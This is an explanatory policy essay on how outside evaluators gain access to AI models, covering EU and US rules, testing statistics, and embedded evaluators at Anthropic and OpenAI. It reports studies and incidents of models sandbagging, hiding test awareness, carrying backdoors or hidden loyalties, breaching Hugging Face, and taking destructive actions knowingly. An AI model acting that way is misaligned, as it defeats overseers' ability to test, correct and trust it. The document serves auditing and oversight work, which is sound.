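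The promise most naturally covers evaluators the company has selected. The researcher with two hundred self-harm jailbreaks would probably not benefit from it unless she had applied and been accepted. Her subject might also count against her, because self-harm is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

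Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promises to evaluators. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance with the act another way.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the act against these companies. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

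These powers are strong, but they belong to the Commission, so an academic who suspects that a model is dangerous cannot use them to gain access to it. The experts the Commission appoints work on its questions, and an official scientific panel can alert it to a risk. The act gives companies that build products on a model a formal right to complain, but it does not give researchers the same right. If a signatory closed an evaluator's account in retaliation, the evaluator could tell the Commission but would have no obvious equivalent of the right that DRI enforced in Berlin.

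### The United States

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act would have created a rule similar to Article 40(4). Besides providing a safe harbor for scraping, it would have let researchers at universities and nonprofits submit projects to the National Science Foundation and required platforms to supply data for those the foundation approved. The bill has never passed, and it was written for social media rather than chatbots.

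California came closer to requiring audits of AI companies. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later without that duty. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Before releasing a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside auditors.

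New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, so it too requires companies to publish frameworks and report incidents but gives outsiders no right to test a model.

The main federal development of 2026 is a voluntary accord. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether those controls work, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open whether Congress should later turn these steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert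 and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the 31st and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

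These auditors will be contractors whom the company chooses and pays. Their checks of the company's controls will be useful, but they will not give journalists or academics access. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the question is fair because most AI auditors, unlike financial auditors, do not answer to a professional regulator. The accord may matter most at companies that have not already let in outside evaluators such as the nonprofit METR.

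### Objections to compulsory access

Privacy is the oldest objection, and Kogan's Facebook quiz shows why it is serious. Article 40 requires researchers to secure the data and take no more than they need, and DRI had to describe who would handle its data before the Berlin court accepted its request. X's claim to be protecting its users was weak because, as Bekavac and Palmieri note, it was already selling equivalent data to anyone who paid. Still, the users had not agreed to either the sale or the research. The objection is much stronger for chatbots, because people tell them things about their illnesses and marriages that they would never post.

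Companies also worry about trade secrets. Article 40 lets them ask a coordinator to change a request for this reason, but they have to offer an alternative. One is to let researchers send their analysis to the data and take away only the results. OpenMined's *DSA Article 40 after EDMO* recommends making this the default where researchers need more detailed data. OpenMined promotes the technology. The drawback is that a researcher who never holds the data may struggle to notice what the platform left out.

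Security matters most for AI models, because a version without safeguards could help a criminal and stolen weights cannot be recalled. The code of practice therefore lets companies give fewer people access to the riskier versions, apply stricter security to that access, and provide it on their own premises. These risks justify screening evaluators, but not screening out a company's critics, which the code does little to prevent.

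In the United States, companies can also argue that a mandate violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. An access law has a better chance of being upheld, because the company would give researchers existing records without having to describe its own views. But in 2019 another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, ruled for newspapers that had challenged a Maryland law requiring them to publish information about online political ads and give records to state inspectors. The court rejected both requirements, but it limited its ruling to the newspapers and did not decide whether a similar law could apply to a large social media platform.

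## Levels of access to a model and what each can show

Once a model is on the market, the EU's code of practice promises selected evaluators its reasoning text and a version with few safeguards, but no access to the model's internals. Whether that is enough depends on what they want to find out. An auditor with only a chat window can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but not that it never will.

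### Six kinds of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Replies to her own inputs | Does the chatbot give voters the wrong registration deadline? | Did the model refuse, or did a filter block the reply? |
| Output probabilities | The model's score for each possible next token | How likely is the wrong answer to this question? | Why does the model favor that answer? |
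| Fine-tuning | The ability to train the model further on her own examples | Can a few examples bring back an ability that safety training suppressed? | Would the released model show that ability to ordinary users? |
| Raw reasoning text | The unedited text the model generates before its answer | Did the model write that it might be in a test? | Did it detect the test without writing so? |
| White-box access | The weights, and the activations (the numbers a model computes while processing an input), to read or change | Does the model behave differently when she suppresses the internal signals linked to being tested? | Did the company know about a flaw before release? |
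| Outside-the-box access | Documents, code, training data and interviews with staff | Did the company know about a flaw before release? | How will the model answer a prompt nobody has tried? |

The phrase "outside-the-box access" comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which also uses "grey-box" for partial access to a model's internals, such as its output probabilities. That paper treats fine-tuning as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies most fine-tuning as grey-box. The later paper also counts access to reasoning text and to versions without safeguards as black-box, because the tester still sees only what the model writes. "Black-box access" in an audit report could therefore mean that a member of the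 public used a chat window, or that a government institute tested an unreleased model that its maker never trained to refuse requests.

The length of access matters as well as its depth. Charnock and colleagues report that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In a few days, testers can run the tests they already have but can seldom design new ones or make much use of many internal documents.

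### The limits of a clean test

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 questions and gets no harmful answers. Let p be the true failure rate, meaning the share of all such questions that would produce a harmful answer, and let n be the number of questions she sent. If the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. She looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

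(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3, and therefore:

p ≈ 3/n

If an auditor sends a chatbot 3,000 queries and gets no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million similar questions from users would produce 100,000 harmful answers. The true number could be zero, but the test can't rule out 100,000. To lower the upper bound to 100, the auditor would need 3 million queries with no harmful answers.

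Under a rate limit of 100 queries a day, the auditor needs a month to run the first 3,000 queries and about 82 years to run 3 million. If her access ends after a week and none of her 700 answers is a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.43%, so there could still be as many as about 430,000 failures.

An unannounced model update can make her result wrong. If the company changes the model after her 1,500th query, only the second half of her data describes the current version, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. If the change comes after query 2,900, she has 100 relevant answers and a bound of 3%. She will still report 0.1% because she doesn't know about the update. An update is more likely to happen during her testing if she tests slowly.

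The calculation also holds only if her questions resemble the ones people ask. She would learn little about other questions from three thousand rewordings of one. People who attack a model don't choose their prompts at random, and a jailbreak that works every time can exist no matter how many prompts she tests without finding a failure.

Output probabilities help with some of this. Suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question about voting 0.04% of the time. An auditor who sees only the replies would need about 7,500 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the wrong answer at least once. If the interface shows her the probability of each word, she can read the 0.04% from a single query. But she learns it only for that question, and a long answer is much harder to analyze this way than a single word.

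### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too limited for a rigorous audit. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter. A model might have a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who never entered the trigger would miss the backdoor, even after thousands of tests.

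Black-box testers can't test a model separately from its filters. A company that knows the test questions can train its model to answer them well without fixing the underlying problem. Asking the model to explain its answer is unreliable too, because the explanation may not match how the model produced the answer.

An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input would push the model toward a bad reply, while a black-box tester would have to search for them. For some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers computed a string of text against an open-weight model, then tried it on the closed ones. This supports the view that white-box tools find flaws people would miss, but it also means outsiders can sometimes use those tools against a closed model without its maker's help.

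Casper and colleagues also give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, she can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, she can also train a small classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adjusting its answers to that information. This would be stronger evidence than a few hundred even-handed replies, although the classifier might fail because it is a poor one.

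*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit. Such testing works on any kind of model and provides evidence about the system itself, which an auditor cannot get from the company's documents alone. But the paper goes too far in describing the results as guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, because models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test.

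The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. An auditor who wants to show that a chatbot misleads voters needs only a set of wrong answers. The argument for deeper access is strongest for certifying that a model is safe, which requires ruling out failures nobody has seen.

### What deeper access has revealed

Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to edit the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed passages about possibly being in a test, the rate of covert misbehavior rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in another comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) notes that this experiment is impossible with black-box access. A tester who saw only o3's actions would have underestimated how often it covertly misbehaves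 when it shows no sign of detecting a test.

Reading the reasoning text only partly solves the problem. Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model and found signs of unstated test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model had written down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites about 29%, but that is a different measure, from Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of test awareness, some kinds of misaligned behavior increased.

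Anthropic reports that as a related model, Mythos 5, carried out some reckless or destructive actions, its activations indicated awareness that they were transgressive. A transcript might have made the same actions look like honest mistakes. But Anthropic took these measurements on its own models, and an outsider would need similar access to check them.

Auditors could also lose the reasoning text as a source of evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research group IAPS, says that much of what researchers know about sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability, comes from reading this text. IAPS warns that competition may push developers toward models that no longer reason in words people can read.

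Researchers can test auditing methods more fairly by planting a hidden behavior in a model and asking other people to find it. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. A second team tried to identify those two using transcripts, prompts and classifiers trained on activations. It judged only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. The classifiers gave better leads than the transcripts, but unrelated quirks in the models set off false alarms.

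The second team then got permission to fine-tune the models, and its score rose to two out of five, which is still poor. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but the team still struggled to identify them because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too. Fine-tuning was therefore a good way to measure what a model can do but a poor way to establish whether it had been hiding the ability. Someone who tests for dangerous capabilities mainly needs to know what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues caution that planted sandbagging may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises on its own.

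The best evidence that deeper access does not always help auditors comes from *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and had an AI agent investigate each one with different tools. The agent could make ten guesses per model. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58% with the best black-box tool. Every white-box tool did worse than the best black-box tool, and one lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

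In that black-box tool, a second AI model wrote many varied openings, and the tested model continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. A person with only a chat window couldn't do this. The tool's advantage also depended on how a model had learned its hidden behavior. The agent still succeeded in 82.6% of attempts on models that had learned from documents describing the behavior, even after the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to use good evidence when a tool supplied it, so a more capable investigator might get more from the white-box tools. White-box access gives auditors more options, but they don't yet know how to use all of them.

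*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities (2025)* reports that the success of some attacks that altered a model's weights or activations correlated with the success of new prompt-only attacks. A tester who can make such alterations could therefore get some warning about jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet, including for a closed product whose users can't access the weights.

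Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that no test of the finished model would find. Independent researchers who examined widely used training datasets found child abuse material that others had overlooked. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a hidden loyalty in a model and report that black-box audits mostly missed it, while a review of the training data caught it. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a final version could not have caught incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo earns its income from evaluations and would benefit from wider access, but the timing of the breach supports its argument.

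### Structured access

Structured access is a compromise in which a company keeps a model on its own servers and controls how each group may use it. The research group GovAI suggested in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* that companies give researchers logins with deeper access than customers get.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed 12 researchers to find out what such a login should include. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, compared with only 1 of the 18 academic papers. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access often decided which projects they took on. One described a study of how models respond to fine-tuning, which would be impossible without a practical way to fine-tune them.

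Missing information can also undermine a finished study. One author had explained a model's behavior on the assumption that the company had trained it with human feedback. After publication, the author learned that the company had not, so the explanation no longer applied.

Bucknall and Trager proposed a research API with these features:

- clear information about which model the researcher is using and how the company trained it
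- output probabilities and control over how the system picks each token
- continued access to old versions after the company releases new ones
- fine-tuning
- sets of related models that differ in one respect, such as size

Continued access to a fixed version would solve the problem of the silent update in the earlier example. The interviews also produced a finding that favors the companies. Many evaluations at the time needed only ordinary queries, although researchers expected this to change.

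Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access for dangerous-capability evaluations. Level 1 includes queries, reasoning text, versions of the model without safeguards and basic information about training. They consider it the minimum under the EU code, and enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. Level 2 adds output probabilities, fine-tuning and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests, and suits a model much more capable than the last one. Level 3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data.

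They believe companies could offer Level 2 now, since some have provided parts of it. Level 3 was still experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model, though they had only public information.

In May 2026, Apollo Research proposed a simpler rule, which it calls access parity. If a company's own testers used some type of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the company can show that they don't need it. The rule would keep up with the technology without anyone having to rewrite a list. But a company that never examines its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them.

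### Why open-weight results may not carry over

Researchers who download an open-weight model can query it, read its probabilities and any reasoning text, fine-tune it and inspect its activations without permission. No company can limit their queries, and their copy of the model doesn't change unless they change it. The auditor who would need 82 years for 3 million queries could run them as fast as her hardware allowed. But she might still lack outside-the-box access, since a company can publish the weights and withhold the training data and its internal test results.

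A closed chatbot is usually more than a set of weights. The company may add hidden instructions, filters and tools such as web search. If a jailbreak makes an open-weight model give instructions for self-harm, a closed chatbot might still resist the same prompt because its maker trained it differently or because a filter blocks the reply. A closed chatbot can also have faults that an open model lacks. If it gives voters bad information because its search tool picks unreliable websites, studying an open model without a search tool won't reveal the cause. Even a product built on the same open weights may behave differently if the company adds its own instructions and filters.

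Some abilities also appear first in closed models. In 2023, a researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed complained that large open models struggled to keep track of names such as x and y that stood for other words, while GPT-4 did so easily. The example is old, but researchers studying the newest abilities can still find that only closed models have them.

Open models are most useful for developing methods. The sandbagging game and the main AuditBench experiments both used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B because researchers could plant a behavior in it and check whether a tool found it. If a tool fails under those conditions, its results on a closed model probably shouldn't reassure anyone. Even a tool that succeeds still has to be shown to work on the closed model, and only the company can allow that testing.

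### Why companies limit access, and how they could secure it

Companies have several reasons to keep auditors away from a model's internals. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Details of the training data and methods would help competitors, and researchers have worked out parts of a closed model's design even from its output probabilities. An auditor who works with several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. Internal records may contain customers' data, and privacy law restricts access to some datasets. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls can limit what foreign nationals may see.

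These reasons justify different restrictions. The risk of theft is a strong reason not to give an auditor a copy of the weights, but a much weaker reason not to let her run an analysis on the company's computers. Auditors also pose a risk to trade secrets, but companies already accept that risk from their employees. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

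One technical answer is remote analysis of the kind OpenMined recommends for platform data, in which the auditor receives only the results. The auditor could develop the analysis on a mock version of the model and then submit it to run on the real one. It is hard to decide which results are safe to return, because certain combinations of numbers could let someone reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues described designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface as an open research problem.

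Auditors could also work in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, and companies planning a merger use "clean rooms" to let a small team examine confidential records. OpenAI's pilot with outside evaluators in November 2026 also uses a secure on-site environment. The nuclear and merger examples show that outsiders can handle secrets under strict rules, but they are weaker evidence about AI, where a few numbers copied from a screen might matter.

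On-site work also has a disadvantage for the auditor, because the company may be able to watch her tests and later train its model to pass them. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer chip, could protect both sides by running the test without showing the company the questions or the auditor the weights. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia H100 chips with software from OpenMined, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require everyone involved to be online at once, and that such privacy tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

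Companies can also stage access, giving an auditor more only when the risk or her question requires it. They can issue accounts that expire, restrict each person to the files she needs, and record what she opens. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, details of the design, and the scores their filters produced, to help them find weaknesses. This is the best evidence that companies can share sensitive material for testing, but companies can more easily trust government institutes with secrets than a small nonprofit or a journalist.

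Security measures also cost money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the most basic of their four levels of assurance, and $1 million or more at the next level, which involves more access to non-public information.

When a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as auditors in other fields do. For example, if a company claimed its training data had not been tampered with but would not let anyone examine the data, the auditor would decline to confirm the claim and explain why in her report.

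## Evaluators working inside AI companies

For years, outsiders who wanted more than ordinary customer access to a closed AI model needed an invitation from the company that made it. Companies invited a few evaluators to test new models shortly before release, usually under a confidentiality agreement. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some evaluators work inside their companies. An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organization but has continuing access to a company's internal systems to assess risk.

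### From short trials to embedded teams

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since the launch of GPT-4 in 2023. The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do on their own, took part in some early tests of this kind, which ran under non-disclosure agreements. METR said it lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Its staff also worried the public would assume that METR was officially overseeing the companies and that it would raise the alarm if it saw anything dangerous.

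The trials gradually became more substantial. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that it had given early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved during development) and candidates for the final version to METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes. Outsiders tested whether GPT-5 would deceive its overseers, carry out cyberattacks or help plan laboratory work.

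Apollo Research gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model is not enough. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before release, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested.

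METR had already begun to examine companies as well as models. In 2025 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, and the drafts it read included passages withheld from the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning text, and unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies had approved which non-public information it could disclose.

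After OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face that summer, METR investigated and published its findings in August. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" in an essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. On September 12, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord on outside auditors.

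*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the incidents had also persuaded some researchers and executives that AI development should slow down. This gave the companies another reason to let evaluators in, because a company that slows down loses ground if its rivals only pretend to do the same. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying promises to slow down.

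### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

A review from spring 2026 shows what METR could do with unpublished documents before Anthropic gave it a place in the office. In a February report, Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It reasoned that the model could not yet replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, it wrote, believed the model had reached that threshold.

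According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the review began on March 6, when Anthropic shared an unpublished supplement with a small METR team. The supplement contained an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and the survey questions. The team could discuss this material with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. The team also used evidence from a previous review, for which Anthropic had shown METR five passages missing from the public version of a report and answered more than two dozen questions.

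The survey turned out to be weak. On the most important question, the lowest answer an employee could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording also suggested that its purpose was to rule out the danger.

Five employees initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. But it told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic had publicly disclosed the follow-up but not the missing answer. METR listed this as a significant issue in its original review, and wrote an updated version expecting Anthropic to correct the report.

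METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but did not think the report had established this. METR's judgment of the risk also relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so it could not fully check whether anyone had felt pressure to change an answer.

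METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on March 25, a draft on April 14 and two finished versions on April 27. Under their non-disclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information, and METR could tell readers of any removals. Anthropic removed nothing. It could also have vetoed the review, but METR was free to say publicly that the review was under way, so a veto would have raised questions.

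The veto lasted into the fall. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic again made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after hearing its comments.

### METR's place at Anthropic

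On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic gave up the right to veto their risk assessments but kept the power to require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports.

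Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR's staff can read this material and tell the public what they conclude.

The first major result came on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on the project from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the company's use of AI. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyze data.

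METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the speedup, perhaps 80%.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This reason is stronger here than it would be in most audits, because a competitor who used the information to develop AI faster could add to the danger METR was assessing.

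But the redactions did more harm because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain how to combine it. Outside scientists therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where they might have disagreed. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

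Anthropic did not use its redaction power to prevent disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the company's models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a conclusion a company might prefer to keep private.

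### OpenAI's pilots

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, which it calls embedded assessors. Each has a specific project:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own controls or those of their successors. They will examine training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.
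- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring systems as well.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and attempts to game a task.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will analyze models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

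OpenAI says it will give the assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the project. METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will have selected evaluations, many transcripts and a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more, and OpenAI will decide whether to provide it. Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

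| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Systems | Nearly the same internal tools as the company's own risk team | Selected models, data and records |
| Contact with staff | About fifteen interviews for the November report | Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with employees who lack prior approval |
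| Payment | None, but free tokens | None for Transluce, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | No company veto | Both publish reports, but Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Company can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

The rules on conversations are among the strictest in the OpenAI pilots. Suppose an employee mentions to an Apollo researcher that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information from such a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

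This protects readers from office rumors and OpenAI from an employee's honest mistake. But if the employee isn't on the approved list, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with them. That would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a superior's decision in confidence.

Another problem is that Transluce has agreed not to publish any results about OpenAI's internal-only models. OpenAI can't remove a finding about a released model simply by calling the model confidential, but if Transluce found that an internal model was unusually deceptive, the public report would have to leave this out. Apollo argues for embedding evaluators because models can do harm before release, so the restriction keeps some of the most relevant evidence from the public. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, so at least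 someone outside OpenAI's management will see them.

OpenAI can also ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay of a few weeks would matter little for a study of last year's training methods, but it could make a warning about a model in current use much less useful.

The pilots have end dates, though OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027. Transluce's list of terms does not mention compensation or continued access if OpenAI ends the work early. Transluce first raises disputes over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to the company's executives and the board committee. Anthropic has described its arrangement with METR as ongoing, but Gyges argues that the company could revoke METR's role at any time.

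### Five conditions for credible embedding

On September 18, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter to the companies that lists five conditions. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Several work for organizations that have or hope to have embedded staff, so they were partly setting terms for their own work.

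An independent evaluator should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on its findings. METR largely meets these conditions at Anthropic, though the company's redactions limit its editorial control. Transluce is in a similar position at OpenAI, which must also approve Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which suggests it values its independence.

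Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, appears to fail the test. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, although it says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture would have a lot to lose from a report that ended the relationship.

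The Forum wants several organizations to cover different risks and explain where they disagree. OpenAI has four assessors, but their initial projects all concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Anthropic's group covers a wider range of risks because it includes SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, but its other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. Neither company has announced an embedded team to study discrimination or election information.

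**Transparency.** Evaluators should be able to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to speak freely to the company's board. Redactions should be temporary and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. METR has the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, a much wider power than the Forum recommends. OpenAI lets Transluce speak freely to its board, but the ban on publishing about internal-only models goes beyond temporary redaction.

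**Protection from retaliation.** A company should not be able to punish an evaluator for an unflattering report by suing it or cutting off its funding. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, so Anthropic can't use them to pressure it. But a company can still reward a favorable report with more access. Transluce hopes for deeper access in 2027, and OpenAI will know what Transluce found before deciding the details of that access. In Europe, companies that signed the code of practice have promised not to retaliate against the evaluators it covers, but it would be hard to accuse a company of retaliation for not renewing a pilot.

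Evaluators should have access to the same relevant systems, data and physical spaces as the senior employees who assess the same risks, and should be able to talk to staff one-on-one. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to this standard, but OpenAI's pilots do not, as Transluce acknowledges.

The Forum also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. Transluce plans to document its conditions at OpenAI under the standard, which should make them easier to compare with those at another company. AEF-1 is voluntary, and the Forum says such conditions need more standardization and enforcement.

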